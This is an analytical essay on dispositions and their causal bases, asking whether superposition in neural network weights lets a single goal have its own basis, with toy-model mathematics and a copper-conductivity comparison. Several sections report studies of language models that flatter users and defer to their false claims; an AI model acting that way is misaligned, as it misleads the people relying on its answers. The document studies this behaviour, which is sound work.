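# Superposition and shared dispositional bases: can one set of weights ground a particular goal?

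## Dispositions, their bases and the weights of a network

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions. Glass tends to break when struck, and it has this disposition, fragility, even if nothing ever strikes it. Philosophers usually hold that some further property of the glass, in this case its irregular atomic structure, accounts for the disposition, and they call that property its causal basis. Artificial neural networks have dispositions too. A language model, a network trained to continue text, answers questions, refuses some requests and agrees too readily with others, and one set of internal numbers, the network's weights, underlies all of these tendencies. Many researchers also think that networks represent more things than they have separate places for, which they call superposition. If the weights that support a goal also support many unrelated behaviours, it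 is unclear what makes it true that the network has that goal in particular, and whether anyone could remove the goal without changing the other behaviours.

A model that tends to flatter its users might praise a weak poem and agree when a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5. The same weights also help it write working code and name the capital of Peru. Is there a basis among those weights for the flattery in particular?

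Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, searched for something close to this. They studied deference to a user's false claims, one form of sycophancy, in two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they collected 512 prompts on which it gave way to the user, and estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of those answers. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary factual answers and for following instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, about one in ten million, to zero. Deference fell, even on questions and phrasings not used in the selection, while reading comprehension, factual recall and code generation changed little.

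The same edit also made both models less likely to give up a wrong answer when an expert or a textbook supplied the right one. When the team repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt, about a third of the 1,000 weights came out the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection on fresh samples. So the weights behind the deference also affect how readily the models accept correction from reliable sources. It is harder to tell how many other functions these weights have, because the method excluded any weight on which ordinary answering heavily depends. Code and recall survived the edit, which shows that some weights matter much more to deference than to those skills, but not that deference depends on those weights alone.

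### What a causal basis is

A disposition's *manifestation* is what the object is apt to do, and its *stimulus* is the condition that triggers it. When a fragile vase is struck and breaks, the striking is the stimulus and the breaking is the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes canonical names, which state both, such as "the disposition to break in response to being struck", from conventional names such as "fragile", which don't specify them. Specifying them can be hard, and it is not clear, for instance, whether a house of cards that collapses has manifested fragility.

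"Sycophantic" is a loose conventional name that probably covers several dispositions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind deference to false claims also produces overpraise of a user's work or excessive validation of a user's moral views. Anyone looking for the basis of sycophancy therefore has to choose a stimulus and a manifestation first.

The best-known definition of a causal basis comes from *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson. It defines a causal basis as the property or complex of properties of an object that, together with the stimulus, is a "causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. That covers "surefire" dispositions, where the stimulus always brings about the manifestation. For probabilistic dispositions, the basis and the stimulus need only suffice for the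 relevant chance of the manifestation.

Mark Johnston's example of a packed cup is a problem for this definition. If a fragile cup is dropped in a box full of packing material, it survives, but nothing in the glass has changed and most people would still call it fragile. Its atomic structure and the drop together did not suffice for shattering, so under the 1982 definition the structure is not the basis of its fragility. Alexander Bird's case of a poison and its antidote raises the same problem, since the antidote prevents the death but leaves the poison unchanged. Philosophers say that the packing and the antidote *mask* the disposition, meaning they block its manifestation without removing it.

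An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* avoids the difficulty with a looser definition. A causal basis is a property P such that, whenever an object with P is in the stimulus conditions and produces the manifestation, its having P, together with those conditions, causally explains why it did. The packed cup is no longer a counterexample, because the definition places no demand on cases where the manifestation fails to occur. David Lewis's 1997 alternative defines a causal basis as, roughly, an intrinsic property that would cause the manifestation if the object met the stimulus and kept the property for long enough. This handles a live wire whose fuse cuts the current at the first touch, but it still gives the wrong answer about the cup.

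Masking has a counterpart in language models. Shapira and colleagues lowered deference in several models by placing an instruction against sycophancy at the start of the conversation. No weight changed, so it is natural to say that the instruction masked the tendency to defer, and the looser definition allows the weights to remain the basis of that tendency throughout. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen would resist this description, because they hold that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing.

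The looser definition has a drawback, though, which is greater for networks than for cups. A sufficient condition has to include everything the manifestation needs from the object. In a network, where each layer works on the output of the one before, that may be most of the weights, in which case every behaviour has nearly the same basis. An explanation can pick out a smaller part. A thousand weights may explain why a model gave way to a user, but so may other, overlapping sets of weights, and the definition has no rule for choosing among them. Whether a disposition is identical with its basis or is a further property of the object is a separate dispute.

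### Weights and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Put simply, a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of numbers, applies a non-linear step and passes on the result. The numbers in the tables are the *weights*. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers that pass through the layers are the *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each input. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, with one activation at a time.

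A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, that is, a pattern across many values that grows stronger the more the property is present. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed such directions for three behaviours: agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true one, and praise of the user. For each behaviour, they averaged a model's activations over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not.

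In the early layers the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though the directions moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. Praise lay nearly at right angles to both kinds of agreement in every layer. Adding one of the directions to the activations increased the corresponding behaviour and barely changed the other two.

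This is good evidence that flattery and deference are distinct inside these models. But the evidence is about activations, and one set of weights computed all three directions. Two behaviours can have separate directions at layer 25 and still depend on many of the same weights in earlier layers. The two agreement directions are nearly identical in the early layers, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement share many weights.

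The weights are nonetheless the natural candidate for the basis of a standing tendency. A model that tends to flatter its users has that tendency even when it is not running and has weights but no activations. Two copies of a model share the same weights, and developers change the weights when they retrain a model to alter its habits. Activations are part of the process that leads from stimulus to manifestation, so in the comparison with glass they correspond to the spreading crack, and the weights correspond to the atomic structure.

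Weights do nothing without an architecture, the plan that determines which numbers multiply which, and the same weights in a different architecture would compute something else. Text earlier in a conversation can also create a tendency that lasts only as long as the conversation, and the basis of that tendency includes the text. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling step then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The weights and prompt together determine how likely flattery is, which is the probabilistic case in the 1982 definition.

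Researchers often use activations to find the relevant weights. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, did this with Google's Gemma-2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from these features, traced its strongest signals back to about 3% of the neurons in the layers they examined, and retrained only the weights attached to those neurons.

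In the smaller model, the share of sycophantic choices fell from about 90% to 50% on questions about philosophy and about language-processing research, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. Choosing at random between a sycophantic and a neutral answer would also give 50%, so even the improvements are hard to interpret. A neuron whose activity predicts a behaviour need not be part of that behaviour's basis, and these neurons do not seem to support one uniform tendency to defer.

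### What makes a tendency a goal

A *goal-disposition* is a network's standing tendency to act so as to bring about a certain outcome across a range of situations. This definition is modeled on Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account of desire, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes up in asking whether AI agents can have beliefs and desires. For Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Some philosophers think desire also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences. A goal-disposition does not require these, and a network could have one without wanting anything in the ordinary sense.

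Having a goal requires more than repeating one response. Suppose a model opens every reply with "Great question!" This disposition has a very broad stimulus and a single manifestation, and it would persist with a user who found the phrase irritating. A model with the goal of pleasing its users would drop the phrase for that user. It would praise one person's essay, soften its criticism of another's, and give a third person the blunt verdict she had asked for and would enjoy. These responses have little in common except the outcome they tend to produce. Philosophers call a disposition with several pairs of stimulus and manifestation *multi-track*. A goal-disposition is multi-track in an open-ended way, since no list of responses made in advance would cover it.

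One can test whether a model is pursuing an outcome by changing which actions would lead to it and watching whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Shapira and colleagues tested four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that only factual correctness counted. If the models deferred to users to win their approval, they should have deferred less when the user could not see the answer, but their deference hardly changed. A side task, in which one option earned points only if the user received the response, showed that the models had understood the difference.

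On this evidence, deference to false claims looks more like a response to an assertion in the prompt than a pursuit of approval. But the test does not rule out every other explanation. Training may have rewarded agreement because users liked it, leaving a habit that no longer depends on who is watching. The emphasis on correctness in both conditions may also have weakened any attempt to please.

Stalnaker's definition mentions beliefs, and a goal-disposition needs some counterpart to them, because the actions a network takes towards an outcome depend on how it represents its situation. A model that pursued user satisfaction but misjudged what users like would behave differently from one that had the same goal and judged correctly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some encouragement, reporting that attributing beliefs to early language models was not necessarily useful,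 but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for such attributions to predict what they do. A sceptic could accept these results about prediction and still deny that the models believe anything.

Goal-dispositions also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the possible cases that fit those conditions. This account suits language models, whose tendencies researchers measure as rates. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, which mixed correct and mistaken suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Sonnet 5 is therefore more disposed to defer. How high the rate must be for a model to count as having the disposition depends partly on context, and the same will hold for goals.

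### Distributed storage, many-purpose neurons and superposition

Discussions of shared weights often run together three ideas that have different consequences for whether a goal can have a basis of its own.

*Distributed storage* is the spread of one item over many units. For example, a model might store the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru in several thousand weights across a dozen layers, none of which matters much by itself. This does not imply that the weights also store other items, since they could in principle serve only that fact.

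A *many-purpose* (or "polysemantic") neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a research post on the confusion between superposition and polysemanticity, gives the example of neurons in image models that become active for both poetry and dice. Such neurons are common. When GPT-4 generated short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons.

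In *superposition*, a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles to one another. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent three features. Two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a third cannot be at right angles to both, so reading one feature will pick up a trace of another.

Superposition guarantees that some neurons serve several purposes, because the network represents more features than it has neurons. But superposition is not the only cause. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers using neurons that respond to their sum and their difference. Each neuron then reacts to both numbers and seems to mix them when an observer varies one at a time, even though the network has enough neurons to represent each number separately. Neurons can also serve several purposes because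 the network represents features in some way other than as directions, or because it has memorised its data in something like a lookup table, with no features.

The phrase "distributed representation" is similarly ambiguous. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal research note, distinguishes composition, in which a network represents a thing by combining several independent features (a red square as red plus square), from superposition. The two differ in how they generalise and in which functions a network can easily compute from them.

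If a goal is spread across many neurons, or lies along a direction not aligned with any single neuron, but there is no superposition, a change of coordinates could in principle reveal a direction that represents only that goal. Under superposition, no change of coordinates can do this for every feature at once, and weights that read one feature from a layer will generally also respond slightly to other features in that layer.

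## How superposition makes the same weights serve many features

Superposition lets a network represent more features but makes its readings of them less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends on the angles between the feature directions and on how often the features occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this trade-off in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They supplied the features, so they could check exactly what each network did with every one.

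### The toy model

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature has the value 0 with probability *S*, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. When *S* is close to 1 the features are *sparse*, meaning that most are absent from any one input. The network multiplies *x* by a table of weights *W*, which has *m* rows and *n* columns, to get a list of *m* hidden activations, *h* = *Wx*. Since *m* is smaller than *n*, the network has fewer hidden activations than features.

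It then tries to rebuild the whole input from *h*. It multiplies *h* by *W*ᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, adds a constant (a *bias*) to each result, and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The output is

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce a loss, the sum over all inputs and features of *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)². The importance *Iᵢ* sets how much an error in feature *i* adds to the loss. In one experiment with 20 features and five hidden units, each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before it.

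Column *i* of *W*, written *wᵢ*, is the direction of feature *i* in the space of hidden activations. Entry (*i*, *j*) of the product *W*ᵀ*W* is the inner product of *wᵢ* and *wⱼ*. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, close to 1 for a feature that the network represents and close to 0 for one that it has dropped. Each off-diagonal entry (*i*, *j*) measures interference, the amount that feature *j*, when fully present, adds to the reading of feature *i*. Having 1s all along the diagonal and 0s elsewhere requires at least as many hidden units as features. A network with fewer hidden units must drop some features or accept some interference.

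### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with three colours. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). Each direction has length 1 and lies at 120 degrees to the other two. These are the columns of *W*, so its rows are (1, −1/2, −1/2) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2). Any two of the directions have an inner product of −1/2, which gives this table for *W*ᵀ*W*:

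| | red present | green present | blue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading of red | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| reading of green | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| reading of blue | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

If the bias is 0 and only red is present, with input (1, 0, 0), the hidden activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are (1, −1/2, −1/2). ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. The same happens with green or blue alone, at any strength. Two numbers can therefore represent three features without error if only one feature is present at a time.

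If red and green are both present, the input is (1, 1, 0). Each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the right colours at half strength. If all three colours are present, their directions cancel and the hidden activations are (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading the activations could distinguish white from black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), likewise has the same hidden activations as a medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3).

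The first row of *W*, (1, −1/2, −1/2), holds the weights that connect the first hidden unit to the three colours, and none of them is 0. Deleting that unit therefore affects every colour:

| Input (red, green, blue) | Output of the full network | Output without the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.75) |
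| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

Red vanishes. Green and blue lose a quarter of their strength when they appear alone, and cancel completely when they appear together.

The second unit has a weight of 0 for red only because of how the example is drawn. If all three directions turn by the same angle, *W*ᵀ*W* stays the same and so does every output, but after a turn of 10 degrees, all six weights are nonzero. No turn can give a colour a unit of its own. A unit has a weight of 0 for a colour only if the colour's direction is at right angles to the unit's axis, and that can't be true of two of these directions at once. So each unit always serves at least two colours.

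### Why rare features can share

Suppose each colour is either fully present or absent, and is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. If red and green get a unit each and the output for blue is always the best constant guess, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), all of it from blue. If the three colours instead have directions 120 degrees apart, the squared error is 0 when at most one colour is present, 1/2 when two are, and 3 when all three are, which averages to 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

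The shared arrangement has the smaller error whenever *p* is below one third. If each colour appears in one input out of twenty, the error is about 0.004 for sharing and 0.048 for dropping blue. If each appears in half the inputs, the error from sharing is more than twice the error from dropping blue. Dropping a feature causes an error about as often as the feature occurs. Sharing causes an error only when two features occur together, which happens much less often if the features are rare.

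This depends on the ReLU. Without it, the network would output minus a half for green and for blue whenever red appeared. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. A readout with a ReLU approaches perfect accuracy as the features become rarer, while the best linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are. A failed linear test is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a feature.

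With many features, some of the overlaps will be positive, and ReLU does not remove those. A slightly negative bias helps because it pushes small false readings below 0, and ReLU then sets them to 0. The bias also weakens the true readings a little.

### Which features end up sharing

In the experiment with 20 features and five hidden units, the network trained on dense features represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

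Elhage and colleagues measure what share of a dimension each feature gets. They divide the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto it. In the colour example, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds of a dimension, so the three together use both available dimensions. When the team trained larger networks on equally important features, the shares clustered at values such as 1/2 and 2/3, which correspond to opposite pairs and triangles. They suspect that some of this regularity is specific to the toy model.

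The pattern of sharing also depended on which features occurred together. Networks tended to use directions at right angles for features that often appeared together, and to allow interference between features that never did. When there was too little room for two features that always appeared together, the network kept only their sum.

If large networks follow the same pattern, the features behind a goal would overlap most with features that seldom occur in the same text, so ordinary text would rarely reveal the overlap. Two tendencies that went together throughout training might also share a single direction, so the network would have no separate feature for the goal an observer was looking for. But nobody has shown that goals behave like the features in these experiments, which are independent numbers or simple bundles of them.

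### How many features fit

A space of *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* directions that are all at right angles. If small overlaps are tolerable, the number that fit grows exponentially with *m*, a consequence of a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. The overlaps cannot be as small as one likes, though. According to the Welch bound, among *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least

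√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)))

in absolute value. For three directions in a plane this is 1/2, so the colour example is as good as any arrangement can be. For 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions the bound is about 0.03, which means that interference between any two features in a wide layer can be far milder than it is between red and green.

Small overlaps add up, however. Suppose a hundred other features are active and each overlaps by 0.03 with the feature being read. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 3, which is three times a true signal of 1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the typical total is about 0.3.

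Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results that reflect this difference. They use the toy model's formula with features that are either on or off, and ask only whether the output identifies exactly which features are active. When the active features are chosen at random, suitable directions allow recovery with high probability for up to roughly *m*/log *n* of them. A guarantee for every possible selection holds only up to roughly √*m*. For a particularly even arrangement of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, their theorem guarantees recovery of any three active features, and they also show a set of six that the network recovers correctly.

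A network with superposition can read its features reliably on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. Elhage and colleagues observed something like this when they searched for the small input changes that would worsen the output most. As superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes.

Capacity also depends on how the rest of the network reads the layer. Suppose that at most *k* features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Garg and colleagues (2026) that the layer's width must grow nearly in proportion to *k*² for a single linear map to read every such combination. If the readout instead searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations, the width needs to grow only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of features a layer can hold is therefore defined only for a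 given kind of readout and an acceptable level of error.

### Computing with shared units

The toy model only reconstructs its input. A network disposed to pursue a goal must also compute which action to take, and that computation constrains the weights differently.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its input features. The obvious method uses two hidden neurons per feature, one that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values. When the features were sparse, a network with fewer neurons than features learned to share neurons among them. In one mechanism the team traced, a neuron wrongly excited the output for an unrelated feature, and another neuron inhibited that output strongly enough for the final ReLU to set it to zero.

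Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, described a theoretical network that detects every pair of features present together. Each hidden neuron connects to a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features A and B shows whether both are present. Each neuron contributes to the answers for many pairs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, while the number of pairs grows as the square. These results apply to very large networks, and the constants can be enormous. In a version with a separate input for each feature, the bound grows as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, which for a million features is about 25 billion.

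Shi and colleagues also report that Adler and Shavit (2024) compared the resources needed to store features with those needed to compute them. If only a few on-or-off features are active at a time, a layer of width *m* can store a number of them that is exponential in *m*, but it can compute far fewer. A network design that can produce any chosen list of pair detectors, depending on how its weights are set, needs a different setting for each list, and so enough bits in its weights. For a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, the list can have at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* detectors. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. The limit does not apply to a single regular task, such as detecting all pairs at once, which can take far fewer resources.

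A layer that connects *m* units to *m* others has *m*² weights. So a network can compute many more features than it has neurons, but if the computations have no common pattern, it cannot compute many more than it has weights. This bears on whether a behaviour could have a basis of its own, because neurons may be heavily shared while the weights still contain enough information to specify each computation separately, even if that information is spread across the weights. Methods that try to split weights into components by function might therefore work.

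These constructions show what weights could do, but it is less clear whether training finds such weights. Shi and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows how easily training can appear to have found them. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the architecture had added an unintended linear mixture of the features to the task. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

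Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the task without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, a loss that punishes a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When the researchers transplanted one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. The sharing made the outputs about a fifth too small. Training did produce shared computation here, but this depended on an unusual loss.

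### Do large language models do this?

The strict test would be to list features for one layer of a trained language model, choose a type of readout and an acceptable error, and show that more features can be read out within that error than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no report of such a measurement in any trained network they surveyed. They list as an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one. The evidence so far is indirect, and it is stronger for some parts of a model than for others.

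The evidence for superposition is strongest for the last step of a language model, where the model scores tens of thousands of possible next pieces of text using an activation vector that usually has at most a few thousand numbers. If each piece of text counts as a feature, there are more features than dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025) used a toy model to predict that, under strong superposition, a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/*m* as its width *m* grows. In openly available language models, they found that loss fell in proportion to about 1/*m* to the power 0.91, close to the prediction. Their measurements concern this last step and not the middle layers, where one would expect to find whatever represents a goal.

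Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that individual neurons in earlier layers of the Pythia models responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three such neurons singled out one compound almost perfectly. Superposition would explain this, as they suggested, but they did not try to show that the features outnumbered the neurons. Single neurons also mattered less in larger models. Removing a neuron that detected French raised the loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million weights and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

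In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. Some features responded to specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing the strength of particular features changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their apparent meaning.

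The researchers chose the figure of 34 million, so it is not a count of the features in the model. About 65% of those features never became active in a sample of ten million pieces of text. The method assumes superposition and does not test it. The training also penalises activity, so the small number of active features is partly a product of the method. Shi and colleagues describe an example in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from only two features. A random dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary with two entries. A fitted dictionary can therefore contain far more entries than the data has features.

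The caution of Shi and colleagues seems better founded than the confidence of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who write that there is "ample evidence" of superposition in real models. Their examples include earlier work with sparse autoencoders and the word "tie", whose representation in a language model's vocabulary mixes components related to clothing and to competition records. But the autoencoder results have the weakness just described, and the two components of "tie" could be at right angles, which would not require superposition.

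Superposition in the middle layers is plausible but has not been directly proven. Models can discuss far more people, places and ideas than those layers have dimensions, which suggests superposition, but a model could represent many of these things as combinations of a smaller number of features, which Olah's note calls composition. The case for shared weights doesn't rest on superposition alone, since a model's neurons can serve several purposes without it.

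### What the features share

The toy network's input lists the colours separately, so each colour has its own column of *W*, containing two weights that no other colour uses. The colours share the hidden units. Inside a real network, a layer receives activations in which features are already mixed, so the features also share the weights that act on them.

Suppose a unit in a later layer reads the two hidden activations of the colour example with weights *a* and *b*. Before any ReLU, its response is *a* to red, −0.5*a* + 0.87*b* to green, and −0.5*a* − 0.87*b* to blue. These responses always add up to 0, so any two determine the third. More generally, a unit that reads *n* features from *m* activations has *m* weights to set *n* responses, so at least *n* − *m* of the responses follow from the others.

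Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.87, so the unit responds with 0.5 to red, 0.5 to green and −1 to blue. Changing the weights to 0 and 0.58 removes the response to red and keeps the response to green, but changes the response to blue to −0.5. If only one colour is present at a time, the change to blue doesn't affect the output after a ReLU, which turns both −1 and −0.5 into 0. But if green is fully present and blue is present at half strength, the output rises from 0 to 0.25.

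Red, green and blue all depend on the same two weights, and neither is specific to one colour. The colours differ only in direction, meaning the proportions in which *a* and *b* contribute to the response to each colour.

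## Whether two dispositions with one basis are still two

A copper wire conducts both electricity and heat. These seem to be two dispositions, because a voltage triggers the first and a temperature difference triggers the second. The copper's free electrons appear to be responsible for both. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses the two conductivities of metals as her example of different dispositions with the same causal basis. Physicists understand copper far better than anyone understands a language model, so copper is a good case for asking whether two dispositions can share a basis completely, and whether they would still be two if they did.

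### Heat and current in copper

Some of the electrons in a metal are free, meaning they belong to no particular atom and can move through the whole piece. They carry both electric charge and thermal energy as they move.

The electrical conductivity of a material, σ, is the current that flows through each square metre for a given electric field. In the standard free-electron model of a metal,

σ = *ne*²τ/*m*,

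where *n* is the number of free electrons in a cubic metre, *e* is the size of each electron's charge, *m* is its mass and τ is the average time between its collisions. The charge enters twice because the field pushes each electron in proportion to its charge, and the electron then carries that charge along.

The thermal conductivity, κ, is the heat that flows through each square metre for a given temperature gradient. As in a gas, it equals one third of the heat capacity of the moving particles, times the square of their speed, times τ. The heat capacity of the free electrons in a cubic metre is π²*nk*²*T*/(*mv*²), where *v* is their speed, *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The speeds cancel, and

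κ = π²*nk*²*T*τ/(3*m*).

Dividing one result by the other gives

κ/(σ*T*) = (π²/3)(*k*/*e*)² ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per kelvin squared.

Everything that differs from one metal to another has dropped out of the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity. This is the Wiedemann–Franz law, named after Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz, whose 1853 measurements showed that the ratio is about the same in different metals at the same temperature.

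Copper at 20 °C has an electrical conductivity of about 5.96 × 10⁷ siemens per metre. Multiplying this by the temperature in kelvin (293) and by the Lorenz number predicts a thermal conductivity of about 426 watts per metre per kelvin, which is about 6% higher than the measured value of about 400. Someone who had measured only copper's electrical conductivity could therefore predict quite accurately how well it conducts heat.

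### Where the two come apart

The link between thermal and electrical conductivity fails outside ordinary metals. Diamond conducts heat about five times as well as copper but hardly conducts electricity. Vibrations of its atoms carry the heat, so diamond can conduct heat without free electrons.

The electrical and thermal conductivities of a single piece of aluminium can change in opposite directions. Below about 1.2 K aluminium is a superconductor, and its electrons form pairs that carry current without resistance but carry no heat. As the temperature falls further and fewer electrons remain unpaired, the metal conducts heat far less well than non-superconducting aluminium would at the same temperature. Engineers use strips of superconducting metal as heat switches in very cold refrigerators. A magnetic field destroys the superconductivity and lets heat through, and turning off the field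 stops the heat again.

Vanadium dioxide changes from an insulator to a metal at about 67 °C. In 2017, Sangwook Lee, Junqiao Wu and their colleagues reported that near this temperature, electrons in the metallic form carry only about a tenth of the heat that the Wiedemann–Franz law predicts from the metal's electrical conductivity. They concluded that the electrons move as a kind of collective fluid, in which heat and charge spread independently.

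Some things have one of thermal and electrical conductivity without the other, so the two cannot be the same property in general. This does not show that they are different in copper, because diamond, cold aluminium and vanadium dioxide all differ internally from copper. A better test is to cover a copper block with a thin film of diamond, which leaves the copper itself unchanged. Whatever touches the covered block will receive heat but almost no current, so the film masks the copper's electrical conductivity but not its thermal conductivity.

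### The argument from a shared basis

Suppose that a disposition is identical to its causal basis, and let B be the basis of both electrical and thermal conductivity in copper. Then both conductivities are identical to B, and so to each other. But they seem to be different, so at least one of them is not B.

McKitrick's *Three theses about dispositions* sets out the three main arguments Prior, Pargetter and Jackson gave for their claim that dispositions are distinct from their bases. First, glass may be fragile because of its molecular bonding and something else because of its crystalline structure. Fragility can't be identical with both, since the bonding and the structure are different. Second, the name of a property refers to the same property in every possible situation, so if fragility were identical with its basis, it would be necessarily identical with it. But fragile things could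 have had some other basis. Third, an object could have the bonding without being fragile, because a further structural property might "swamp" the basis.

The argument from a shared basis concerns two dispositions that have the same basis. The arguments from bonding and from names concern one disposition with different possible bases, and the swamping argument concerns a case where the basis is present but the disposition is absent. The argument from a shared basis is easier to resist than the one from bonding. Nobody doubts that molecular bonding and crystalline structure are different, because chemists can describe each of them without mentioning fragility. But an identity theorist disputes that electrical and thermal conductivity are different in copper.

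In *The Identity of Dispositions*, Barton, Grenier and colleagues (2018) give a version of the argument. They imagine a glass in which the same qualities cause both fragility and electrical resistance. They argue that one could still distinguish its disposition to break from its disposition to block a current, so neither disposition is identical with the basis. An identity theorist might answer that we have distinguished two descriptions of one property, just as "the mayor" and "the owner of the bakery" may describe one woman. The argument therefore needs a reason to think there are two dispositions and not only two descriptions.

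### Is a disposition its basis?

David Armstrong identified each disposition with its basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, his most direct argument is that brittleness is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role, a particular microstructure plays that role, and so brittleness is that microstructure. He accepted that a different property might have played the role, and that brittleness would then have been that property. He could therefore say that thermal conductivity is one property in copper and another in diamond.

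This deals with a disposition that has several bases, but it doesn't help when one basis has several dispositions. If having free electrons plays both roles in copper, then copper's electrical and thermal conductivities are one property, and Armstrong would have to accept that. He might not have minded, since he called the contrast between a disposition and the underlying state "a verbal distinction that cuts no ontological ice". But aluminium would then, strangely, have one disposition with two names at room temperature and two dispositions below 1.2 K, when paired electrons carry the current and unpaired ones the heat. It is more natural to say that there were always two roles and that cooling changed what filled them.

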